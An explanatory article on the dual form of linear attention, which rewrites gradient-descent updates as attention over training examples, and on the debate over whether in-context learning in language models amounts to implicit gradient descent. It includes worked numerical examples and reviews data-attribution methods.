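# The dual form of linear attention and in-context learning as implicit gradient descent

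## Background: attention, learning from a prompt, and gradient descent

In in-context learning, a language model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This does not fit easily with the usual picture of machine learning, in which a system learns by adjusting its weights. The standard way to adjust them is gradient descent, which means measuring the error and then moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

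One family of explanations for in-context learning starts from an algebraic identity called the dual form: a linear layer trained by gradient descent computes the same output as linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that carries information between words in a language model. Some researchers read the identity in reverse and conclude that a language model implicitly performs gradient descent, on weights that exist only in the algebra, as it processes the examples in a prompt. The identity is easy to prove, but the conclusion about language models needs much more support, and most of the dispute is about whether that support exists.

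### Learning from a prompt

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. They can give a language model this text to continue:

> Review: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: The whole cinema stood up and cheered. Sentiment:

The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the user takes whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability. Each completed line is a demonstration, an input with its correct output. The unfinished line is the query. No instruction states the task, though the word "Sentiment" is a strong hint.

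Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made this way of using a model famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They call a prompt with several demonstrations few-shot, one with a single demonstration one-shot, and one with only an instruction zero-shot. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the same frozen model scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The demonstrations are other trivia questions, which can hardly supply the missing facts, so some of the gain probably comes from showing what form an answer should take. Despite the word "learning" in the name, Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one from its training.

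They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and found that demonstrations often helped larger models more. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the start of in-context learning at around 100 billion weights, but that threshold seems too sharp given the fairly smooth trends in the GPT-3 experiments.

In fine-tuning, a training program runs the model on each labelled review, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and changes the weights to reduce the error, typically over thousands of examples or more. Afterwards the model can classify a new review with no demonstrations in the prompt, and the change stays until someone trains the model again. In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so the improvement is lost when the demonstrations are removed. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh,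 Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

### A transformer layer in outline

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token.

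Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. In a language model, a causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it, so the query at the end of a prompt can draw on every demonstration. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately by multiplying it by a weight matrix, setting negative entries to zero, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos et al., 2020) points out that attention is the only part that acts across tokens. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer only through attention, which is why explanations of in-context learning concentrate on it.

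Attention and the feed-forward block each have a residual connection, meaning that the layer adds each part's output to that part's input. If x is the query token's vector and a is what attention computes for it, the feed-forward block receives x + a. Attention therefore adds a correction to an existing vector, just as a gradient step adds a correction to existing weights.

Real transformers also rescale the vectors at each layer, mark the position of each token, and run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The algebra of a single head does not depend on these details.

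### Softmax attention and linear attention

Attention begins by multiplying token vectors by three trained matrices. The token that is up for revision gets a query vector q. Every token i that it may attend to gets a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. (The word "query" thus does double duty. It names the unanswered example in the prompt and also this vector q. In the simplest setting the two coincide, because q then encodes the unanswered input.)

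The dot product kᵢ·q multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is large when the key and the query point the same way. Softmax attention, the standard kind, turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with them:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)

Here exp(z) is e raised to the power z, and both sums run over the tokens in view. The attention weights depend on the prompt, unlike the model's stored weights. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, so that the scores don't grow with the size of the vectors. The formula omits this constant because it can be absorbed into q.

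For example, a prompt might contain two demonstrations, the input (1, 0) with output 2 and the input (1, 1) with output 3, and the query input (1, 2). A linear rule multiplies each entry of the input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. The coefficients w = (2, 1) fit both demonstrations, since 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, and no other pair does. On the query they give 2·1 + 1·2 = 4.

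Suppose attention uses the inputs as keys and the outputs as values, so that k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (1, 1), v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 3, and the query is q = (1, 2). This is an idealization, because in a language model the trained matrices produce these vectors and one demonstration usually spreads over many tokens. The scores are k₁·q = 1 and k₂·q = 3. Their exponentials are about 2.72 and 20.09, so the attention weights are about 0.12 and 0.88 and the output is about 2.88.

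Linear attention removes the exponential and the division:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q)

The raw scores now serve as the weights, and the output is 2·1 + 3·3 = 11. Neither 2.88 nor 11 matches the linear rule's 4, and there is no reason to expect a match yet, because nothing in this example has been trained. The more important difference is in how the output depends on the query. Doubling the query to (2, 4) doubles linear attention's output to 22, as it would for any linear rule. Softmax attention's output rises only from 2.88 to 2.98, because it is a weighted average of 2 and 3 and always lies between them.

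Katharopoulos and colleagues wanted linear attention for its speed. Softmax attention compares every query with every key, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Without the exponential, a program can add up the products of keys and values once and reuse the total for every query, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. Unlike the formula above, their version passes queries and keys through a function that keeps all scores positive, and it retains the division. Work on in-context learning often drops both the function and the division, which simplifies the algebra but makes the result less like the models people use.

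### One step of gradient descent

A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W and outputs ŷ = Wx. (Many layers also add a constant vector, which plays no role here.) Training compares ŷ with a target y by means of a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. The squared-error loss is

L = ½ Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)²

where j runs over the entries of the output. The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 in the derivative. The gradient of L collects its derivatives with respect to all the weights, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as that one weight rises. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

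W ← W − η · (gradient of L)

The number η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, works out the gradient one weight at a time. The weight Wⱼₖ, in row j and column k, affects only output j, where it multiplies the input entry xₖ. Raising it by a small amount changes ŷⱼ by xₖ times that amount. The loss in turn changes at the rate ŷⱼ − yⱼ as ŷⱼ changes. Multiplying the two rates gives

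∂L/∂Wⱼₖ = (ŷⱼ − yⱼ) xₖ

Alasmary's layers also apply a nonlinear function to their output, which introduces one more factor. This factor is 1 for a purely linear layer.

Row j, column k of the gradient is thus entry j of the error times entry k of the input. A matrix with this structure is an outer product, and the notation for it is (ŷ − y)xᵀ, a column of numbers times a row of numbers. (A dot product combines two vectors of equal length into one number, whereas an outer product combines two vectors of any lengths into a whole matrix.)

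A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the pattern. Let W start as the matrix that leaves its input unchanged, let the input be x = (1, 3), and let the target be y = (2, 1). The output is ŷ = (1, 3), so the error ŷ − y is (−1, 2), and the gradient is

```
 (−1)·1   (−1)·3         −1   −3
                    =
   2·1      2·3           2    6
```

Both rows are multiples of the input (1, 3), and the error supplies the multipliers. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step changes the weights as follows:

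```
 1   0           1.05   0.15
          →
 0   1          −0.10   0.70
```

On the same input the layer now outputs (1.5, 2), halfway between its old output and the target. A learning rate of 0.1 would have reached the target in one step, and any rate above 0.2 would have increased the error.

It is convenient to fold the learning rate and the minus sign into the error. The result is the error signal e = −η(ŷ − y), here (0.05, −0.1), and the weight change is simply e xᵀ. When a step uses several examples and the loss is the sum of their losses, the changes add up too:

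ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢᵀ

All the error signals in this sum are computed with the weights from before the step. Some papers average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. If the layer has one output, as in the example with w = (2, 1), each eᵢ is a single number and each term of the sum is that number times the input vector.

In a network with many layers, the error signal at an inner layer depends on everything after it. Backpropagation computes these error signals, working from the last layer to the first. The weight change for any linear layer then has the same form as before, error signals times inputs.

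### The puzzle of the frozen weights

A fine-tuned model handles film reviews better because its weights have changed. A few-shot prompt leaves the weights unchanged, yet the predictions still shift towards the pattern in the demonstrations, much as if the model had been trained on them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the mechanisms behind this as still largely unknown. Gradient descent is one candidate explanation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists explanations based on Bayesian inference and on linear regression. These explanations need not exclude one another, since they partly describe the same behavior at different levels.

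The case that in-context learning is implicit gradient descent goes back to two papers posted in December 2022. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence come to run gradient descent internally, on a loss built from the data in the prompt. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that ordinary pretrained language models are "meta-optimizers" whose attention to the demonstrations amounts to a weight update.

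## A trained linear layer is attention over its training examples

Dai and colleagues built their argument on a fact about ordinary training. Each step of gradient descent adds an error signal times an input to a linear layer's weights. With a few lines of algebra, the sum of these updates can be rewritten as linear attention over the training examples.

### The identity

Suppose each training step uses one example. Step i takes the input xᵢ, computes the error signal eᵢ (minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output), and adds the outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights. If the weights start at W₀, then after training they are

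W = W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ

On a new input q the layer outputs

Wq = W₀q + Σᵢ (eᵢxᵢᵀ)q

Matrix multiplication allows regrouping, so (eᵢxᵢᵀ)q equals eᵢ(xᵢᵀq), and xᵢᵀq is the dot product of xᵢ and q. Therefore

Wq = W₀q + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·q)

The sum on the right is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. This is the dual form of the layer. Each example in a batch adds its own term. An example used ten times in training adds ten terms, usually with different error signals.

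The two demonstrations from the earlier example, (1, 0) with target 2 and (1, 1) with target 3, can serve as training data for a layer with one output. Let the weights start at zero, and take one step on both examples with squared-error loss and a learning rate of 1. The untrained layer outputs 0 on both inputs, so the error signals equal the targets, and

ΔW = 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3)

On the query (1, 2), the new weights give 5·1 + 3·2 = 11, the same result linear attention gave earlier as 2·1 + 3·3. The labels act as error signals here only because the layer started at zero. This condition matters when researchers reverse the identity and interpret the values in a prompt as error signals.

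The layer is badly trained. The rule that fits both examples, (2, 1), gives 4 on the query, and the weights (5, 3) give 5 and 8 on the training inputs instead of 2 and 3. The step was too long. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step has error signals 1 and 1.5, the weights become (2.5, 1.5), and the query output is 5.5. The layer now outputs 2.5 and 4 on the training inputs, which is too high, so the second step has error signals −0.25 and −0.5. The weights become (1.75, 1) and the query output is 3.75, already close to 4. Attention over the four stored pairs agrees:

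1·1 + 1.5·3 − 0.25·1 − 0.5·3 = 3.75

### From the perceptron to deep networks

The identity is much older than transformers. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, classifies an input x as +1 or −1 by the sign of w·x. Its weights start at zero. Whenever it misclassifies an example, the learning rule adds that example to w if the correct label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1, so the weights are always a signed sum of the misclassified examples. Columbia University's *Notes on the Perceptron algorithm and kernel methods* (2025) derive the dual perceptron from this, in which a program keeps a list of those examples instead of w and classifies a new input from its dot products with them.

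The dual version uses the examples only through their dot products, so a program can replace the dot product with any kernel, a function that equals a dot product in some larger space of features. For instance, n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations, too many to list when n is large. But if each combination is treated as a feature, the dot product of two examples is 2 raised to the number of original features they share.

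The usual reference for the dual perceptron is Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), who proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that a family of such algorithms converges in a finite number of steps. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, credit them with the result and claim no new mathematics. They wrote out the identity for layers with many outputs inside deep networks, expressed it in terms of keys and values, and computed the attention for trained networks, which to their knowledge nobody had done.

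The identity is exact for any linear layer at any depth and for any differentiable loss, because the derivation requires only an error signal for each input, which backpropagation provides. It covers one layer at a time. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a 2020 result by Pedro Domingos, which treats a whole network as a single kernel machine but holds only approximately.

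In a transformer, the identity applies to the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Each query, key and value therefore includes the output of linear attention over everything the model processed in training. Softmax attention over the prompt then operates on these vectors. Irie and colleagues describe this as retrieval at two levels.

The dual form rewrites the result of a training run that has already happened, so it cannot replace training. In the small example, the values −0.25 and −0.5 can be found only after taking the step that made the outputs too high. A deep network has more of these dependencies. The error signal at one layer depends on the current weights of every layer, and the keys of an inner layer are outputs of earlier layers, which also change during training.

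### Weight decay, momentum and Adam

Few people train large models with plain gradient descent, and the usual additions change what the memory holds.

Weight decay multiplies all the weights by 1 − γ at every step, for some small γ. Since the weights are a sum, every term shrinks by the same factor, including the initial weights. A value stored s steps ago keeps (1 − γ)ˢ of its original size. With γ = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a program could drop old pairs with almost no effect on the output, which would limit the size of the memory.

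Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous weight change to each step, so an example's update keeps adding to the weights after its own step. The multiplier on that update is 1 at first, then 1 + μ, then 1 + μ + μ², and it approaches 1/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, these values are 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and the limit is 10. The stored pairs stay the same, and the dual form needs only the age of each pair as extra information. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes momentum as a second memory, in addition to the layer's own, that compresses past gradients.

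Adam, a standard optimizer for transformers, fits the scheme less well. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so every weight has its own divisor. In the running example, the first gradient is −(5, 3), so the divisors are 5 and 3 and both weights rise by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (1, 1) and the query output is 3. Attention can reproduce this output if the keys change too. Dividing the entries of each input by 5 and 3 gives the keys (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.33). Their dot products with the query are 0.2 and 0.87, and 2·0.2 + 3·0.87 is 3 after rounding.

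But the divisors depend on both examples together, so neither key depends only on its own example. In a layer with several outputs, each output also has its own set of divisors, so an example needs a separate attention weight for every output, whereas attention as normally defined has a single weight per key. The output is still a sum over training examples, but it is not quite linear attention. Schlegel and colleagues build networks that actually store a pair for every example. They derive rules for weight decay and momentum but say they do not yet know how to derive one for Adam.

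### What the dual form implies

In the dual form, the memory grows with the length of training, while the weight matrix stays the same size. Irie and colleagues estimate that storing the inputs to one attention layer of GPT-3 over 300 billion training tokens would take 14 petabytes. At the same precision, a weight matrix with 12,288 rows and columns takes about 0.6 gigabytes.

Storing the training examples doesn't improve the layer by itself, because the two forms compute the same function. Irie and colleagues suggested that retrieving the examples with a more powerful method, such as softmax attention, might make better use of them. Schlegel and colleagues tried this four years later. They showed that the old error signals are still the right values to store when a kernel replaces the dot product, but not with softmax attention, where each new key changes the denominator and therefore the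 output for other queries. They derived a new learning rule for a weighted version of softmax. In one experiment, they replaced the feed-forward blocks of a small image transformer with growing memories. After one pass through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the modified transformer reached 54.4% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary version.

Training doesn't change the layer's output for a query q that is orthogonal to every training input, because all the dot products are zero and only W₀q remains. If the inputs in the running example had a third entry that was 0 in both training examples, the output for the query (0, 0, 1) would equal the third initial weight.

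Irie and colleagues also conclude that nothing is "forgotten", since every pair stays in the sum and only retrieval can fail. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) repeats the point and adds that a loss of access may be temporary. This is true of the memory in the dual form, but the trained layer holds only the total. Later terms can cancel earlier ones, as the negative error signals did in the second step above, and nobody can recover the separate terms from the matrix. Weight decay also shrinks old terms.

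Nobody can recover the training pairs from the weights alone, because different sets of pairs can produce the same weights. The weights (5, 3) are 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1), but they are also 5·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1), and (0, 1) was never a training input. Likewise, the four pairs from the two-step run can be replaced by two pairs, with values 0.75 and 1, that give the same output on every query. Outputs can be traced to particular training examples only if someone records the pairs during training.

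### Looking at the attention in trained networks

Irie and colleagues did record them, for small models. Their main network had two hidden layers of 800 units, and so three linear layers. They trained it with plain stochastic gradient descent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, for 3,000 steps of 128 images each. This produced 384,000 stored pairs per layer. Across the three layers, the inputs alone came to roughly 900 million numbers, compared with 1.3 million weights. The network classified 97% of the test images correctly.

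For each test image, they computed the dot product with every stored input, layer by layer, and summed the results by digit class (using absolute values in the first layer, where the products can be negative). They checked whether the class with the largest total matched the network's prediction. The figures are averages over five runs, and guessing would give about 10%.

| Layer | Correctly classified images: largest total matches the answer | Misclassified images: matches the network's wrong answer | Misclassified images: matches the true digit |
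|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network misclassifies an image, the totals match its wrong answer about three times as often as the true digit, so they do track what the network computes. Individual training examples are less reliable. For one test image of a 6 that the network classified correctly, some of the highest-scoring training images were zeros.

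Part of this result has a simpler explanation, though. In the second and third layers, adding up the dot products for a class gives the dot product with the sum of that class's stored vectors. The test therefore measures whether a new image's vector points in the same direction as the vectors of a class. Good classifiers tend to arrange their hidden vectors that way, and the match would be the same whatever the error signals were.

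In another experiment, Irie and colleagues trained the network on MNIST for 3,000 steps and then on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, for 3,000 more. Accuracy on clothing reached 85%, but accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%, a loss known as catastrophic forgetting. They note that masking the pairs from the second phase would restore the old accuracy. This is true by construction, because removing those pairs from every layer leaves exactly the weights of step 3,000. Their finding that digits attend strongly to clothing is more informative. The network classified one clear image of a 1 as a 3, and in the last layer the class with the largest total attention was dresses, which also have the label 3. A network trained on both datasets together reached 97% on digits and 87% on clothing, although attention again crossed between the datasets in the later layers.

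They also trained two small language models, one on WikiText-2, which is about two million words of Wikipedia, and one on a book of Aesop's fables. Both were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. For a test sentence about a warship that began "Her principal role", the three training positions with the most attention were the words "main", "secondary" and "primary" in similar sentences about other warships. A sentence about Nina Simone's "first hit song" has much the same structure but was not among them, so the match seems to involve topic as well as grammar. These are a few examples without an overall score, so they are best taken as illustrations.

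### Do dot products show which examples mattered?

In all of these experiments, the researchers examined only the attention weights xᵢ·q, not the error signals eᵢ. But an example's contribution to the output is the product eᵢ(xᵢ·q), and one factor can be large while the other is small. With the usual classification loss, the error signal at the last layer is the learning rate times the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. This is nearly zero for an example that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence, so such an example can be almost identical to the query and still contribute almost nothing to the output. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying the attention weights by the size of the error signal and saw no consistent trend. They suggest this is probably because the size ignores the signs of the error signal's entries.

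An earlier method keeps the signs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights of the final layer, and train until the gradient is zero. At that point the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the n training examples, which gives

W = Σᵢ αᵢfᵢᵀ, with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · (gradient of example i's loss with respect to the output)

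where fᵢ is the input to the final layer for example i. This looks like the dual form with the history removed. The penalty acts as weight decay, so the initial weights have faded away, and each example appears once, with an error signal from the end of training. A positive product αᵢ(fᵢ·f) means that the example raises the score of a class for the new input f, and a negative product means that it lowers the score.

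Negative examples can be more useful than positive ones. In one of their tests, an animal classifier mislabelled 15 of 181 antelope images, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative examples for all 12. They showed antelopes next to other animals, such as zebras or elephants, and carried the other animal's label. Dot products alone would have shown that these images resembled the misclassified ones, but not that they pushed the answer away from "antelope".

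The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes two limits of the method: it considers only the final layer, and it requires a penalty on that layer. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the final layer with a support vector machine, a classifier whose weights depend only on the training examples near or across the boundary between classes. Most examples then contribute exactly zero, so the explanation is shorter.

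Yolcu and colleagues compared several methods on two tasks that pull in different directions. In the class test, the training example with the highest score should belong to the class the network predicted. In the label test, they gave some training images wrong labels and checked how early these appeared in a ranking by total score. The comparison included influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if someone removed an example and retrained, and SIM, which measures how similarly two inputs affect the network's outputs and does not use the gradient of the loss. The scores for MNIST were:

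| Method | Class test | Label test |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | 0.979 | 0.030 |
| DualView | 0.979 | 0.709 |
| Representer points | 0.763 | 0.499 |
| Influence functions | 0.107 | 0.991 |
| Random scores | 0.100 | 0.500 |

SIM almost always finds an example of the right class, and it ranks the mislabelled images near the end. Influence functions show the opposite pattern. Like a plain dot product, SIM lacks an error signal, although it uses gradients across the whole network and takes the training label into account. Similarity seems to be good for finding lookalikes but bad for finding the examples that forced the weights to change.

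Representer points complicate this, because they include an error signal and still do no better than chance on the label test. Yeh and colleagues had reported that representer points find mislabelled images about as well as influence functions do. The results probably differ because Yeh and colleagues ranked examples by the size of αᵢ alone, whereas Yolcu and colleagues ranked them by the full product over many test images. The error signal may be better at finding wrong labels when it isn't multiplied by the dot product.

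*dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing language model outputs to training data, represents each layer's gradient by the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. These are the keys and (up to the learning rate) the values of the dual form. *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients during training. This is closer to the dual form than the common practice of computing gradients from the finished model, because the error signals computed with the final weights differ from those that produced the weight updates.

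Even the exact product does not measure the effect of removing an example from training. If training in the running example continues until the layer fits both targets, the weights become (2, 1), which is 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1). The examples then contribute 1·1 = 1 and 1·3 = 3 to the query output of 4. Without the second example, training from zero would end at (2, 0) and output 2, a drop of only 2 even though that example contributed 3. Without the first, it would end at (1.5, 1.5) and output 4.5, an increase even though that example's contribution was positive. The mismatch arises because removing one example changes the error signals of the other, while the recorded pairs come from a run with both.

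## Reading attention to demonstrations as a weight update

The dual form rewrites a trained layer as attention. Dai and colleagues used the same algebra in reverse, rewriting attention over a prompt as a layer whose weights have changed.

### The derivation

The tokens of the film-review prompt fall into two groups. The completed lines supply the demonstration tokens, and the unfinished line supplies the query-side tokens. The model predicts the label at the last token, so q is that token's query vector, and attention mixes values from both groups. Dropping the softmax and the scaling constant leaves linear attention:

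output ≈ Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

Here j runs over the query-side tokens and i over the demonstration tokens. Since v(k·q) equals (vkᵀ)q, each sum is a matrix times q:

output ≈ (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q + (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL)q

The subscripts ZSL and ICL stand for zero-shot learning and in-context learning. Without demonstrations, the second sum is empty and only W_ZSL q remains, so Dai and colleagues treat W_ZSL as the initial weights and ΔW_ICL as an update to them.

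In the running example, ΔW_ICL is (5, 3), the same matrix that one gradient step from zero weights produced. The example has no query-side tokens yet, so suppose we add one with key (0, 1) and value 1. Then W_ZSL is (0, 1), the total is (5, 4), and the output on the query (1, 2) is 13. Attention gives the same result, 2·1 + 3·3 + 1·2 = 13.

Dai and colleagues call the demonstration values "meta-gradients" because they occupy the position of the error signals in the dual form. In other work on learning to learn, the term usually means a gradient taken through a whole learning process. They call the pretrained model the "meta-optimizer" because its forward pass produces these values, and they call the whole process "implicit finetuning". Ordinary fine-tuning and in-context learning both add a matrix to W_ZSL, but fine-tuning gets its gradients by backpropagation, while in-context learning gets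 its meta-gradients by forward computation.

Dherin and colleagues define an implicit update as one that the hardware never computes, although the output is the same as if the update had happened. The derivation supports only this sense of "implicit". The conference version of the paper by Dai and colleagues has "Secretly" in its title instead of "Implicitly", which suggests the stronger claim that the update really does take place, out of sight.

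### Five premises

Getting from the derivation to a claim about language models takes five steps:

1. Attention in a real language model is close enough to linear attention.
2. Linear attention to the demonstrations has the same effect on the query as adding a matrix to W_ZSL.
3. That matrix is a step of gradient descent.
4. The demonstration values are the error signals of that step.
5. In-context learning is therefore a kind of fine-tuning.

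Only premise 2 is algebra. It only requires regrouping v(k·q), so it holds for any keys, values and query. Dherin and colleagues derive the same matrix for any stretch of a prompt, even one without demonstrations. The algebra also doesn't determine where the initial weights end and the update begins. In the running example, we could include the first demonstration in the initial weights, making them (2, 1), and count only the second as an update, (3, 3), and the total would still be (5, 4).

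Premise 1 is an approximation, and Dai and colleagues present it as one. They adopt the linear form "for ease of qualitative analysis" and warn in their limitations section that standard attention may work in a more complex way and needs further study. The two forms can give very different outputs, such as 2.88 and 11 in the original running example. In their title and abstract, Dai and colleagues state the conclusion more firmly than this caveat allows.

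Later papers have often adopted this argument. *Batch-ICL* (2024) bases a new prompting method on the meta-optimization view. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates the identity as a lemma, adds a version for softmax attention, and takes the result as confirmation that in-context learning and gradient descent are equivalent. Whether the result confirms this depends on premises 3 to 5.

### Every matrix is a gradient step on some loss

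The dual form shows that training on a loss produces a sum of outer products, but it does not follow that every such sum came from training. Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance", because Dai and colleagues specify neither the loss nor the training data.

Supplying a loss afterwards is easy. To make any matrix G come out as a gradient step, multiply each entry of G by the matching entry of W, add up the products, and take

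L(W) = −(1/η) Σⱼₖ GⱼₖWⱼₖ

The gradient of this loss is −G/η everywhere, so one step with learning rate η adds exactly G. For the update (5, 3) and a learning rate of 1, the loss is −(5w₁ + 3w₂). Dherin and colleagues use this construction for their own update formula, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) use it for newer architectures in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the construction proves little, because any sequence of additive updates can be written this way, and that the result is informative only through what the particular gradient measures.

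If we can choose the loss after the fact, premise 3 is true of every matrix, even a random one. It becomes a claim about learning only if we choose the loss in advance and it measures how well the weights fit the demonstrations.

### Are the values error signals?

A value vector is a trained matrix times a token's vector. Unlike an error signal, it is not defined in terms of how far a prediction by W_ZSL is from its target.

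In the running example, the values matched the error signals only because the layer started at zero. With the extra query-side token, the initial weights are (0, 1), which predict 0 and 1 on the two demonstrations. With a learning rate of 1, the error signals are now 2 and 2, but the values are still 2 and 3. The mismatch is larger if the prompt is divided the other way, with the first demonstration counted as part of the initial weights. Those weights are then (2, 1), which fit both demonstrations exactly. A gradient step on the second demonstration would change nothing and leave the query output at the correct value of 4. Attention still adds (3, 3) to the weights, which makes the output 13.

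The causal mask makes this a general problem. The demonstrations come before the query, so their values do not depend on it, whereas W_ZSL consists of the query's own tokens and changes with every query. Under squared error, different initial weights generally require different error signals, and one set of values cannot match them all. A loss whose gradient does not depend on the prediction, such as the made-up loss above, avoids this problem, but its "error signal" then does not depend on any error.

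A simple test is to replace the matrix that produces the values with a random one. Suppose this turns the demonstration values in the running example into −7 and 4. Then

ΔW_ICL = −7·(1, 0) + 4·(1, 1) = (−3, 4)

On the query, this matrix gives −3·1 + 4·2 = 5, and linear attention gives −7·1 + 4·3 = 5. The identity still holds exactly, and (−3, 4) is again a gradient step on some loss. But the update alone gives −3 and 1 on the demonstration inputs, whose targets are 2 and 3, so the model has learned nothing about the task. Dherin and colleagues make the same point about their more general updates, which exist for any weights, including those of an untrained model. Such an identity holds equally for trained and random weights, so it cannot explain why only trained models learn from their prompts.

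A prompt with no labels also passes the test. If we delete "Sentiment: Positive" and "Sentiment: Negative" from the film reviews, or replace the demonstrations with a weather report, every token still has a key and a value, so ΔW_ICL still exists. The weather report does contain targets in the sense that language models train on unlabelled text by predicting each next token, and Dai and colleagues use next-token prediction in the fine-tuning that they compare with prompting. But the causal mask prevents a token's value from depending on the next token, so the value cannot contain the error in predicting that token. A later token's value could contain the error, but only if earlier layers had first carried the prediction there.

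### Inputs and labels in different tokens

Labelled prompts pose a related difficulty, because each term vᵢkᵢᵀ takes its key and its value from the same token. In "Review: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: Positive", the tokens "funny" and "Positive" each contribute their own key and value. To connect the review with its label, an update needs a key from the review and a value from the label. Ren and Liu derive the training set that attention implies and find that each input and its target are two transformations of the same token's vector. The update also has one term per token, so a long review contributes more terms than a short one, though each is a single demonstration.

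The problem does not arise in the running example because we assume that each demonstration is one key with one value. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its output into a single token in their main experiments, and otherwise rely on an earlier layer to combine them.

Language models do seem to combine each demonstration's text with its label, at least for classification. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports that information from the demonstrations collects at the label words in the early layers and that later layers retrieve it from there. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al., 2024) describes three stages: the model encodes each input text, merges the encoding into the label token, and then copies from the label tokens whose merged encodings resemble the query's.

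*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) examines what the values contain. The task was sentence classification with the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar", so the model could not rely on the labels' meaning. Intervening in 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In those heads, the values at each label token contained a lot of information about the label. Yu and Ananiadou propose that the keys and queries measure how similar the new sentence is to each demonstration.

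Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested the two roles separately in three pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion weights. They ran two prompts that differed in one respect, moved selected keys or values from one run into the other, and measured how much of the difference in the answer moved with them. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the values at the label tokens in nine upper layers carried 86% of the effect in Qwen3-4B. When they instead replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the keys at the label tokens carried about four fifths of the effect. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference. About twenty heads in the middle layers pair sentences with labels by writing each sentence's class into the label token that follows it.

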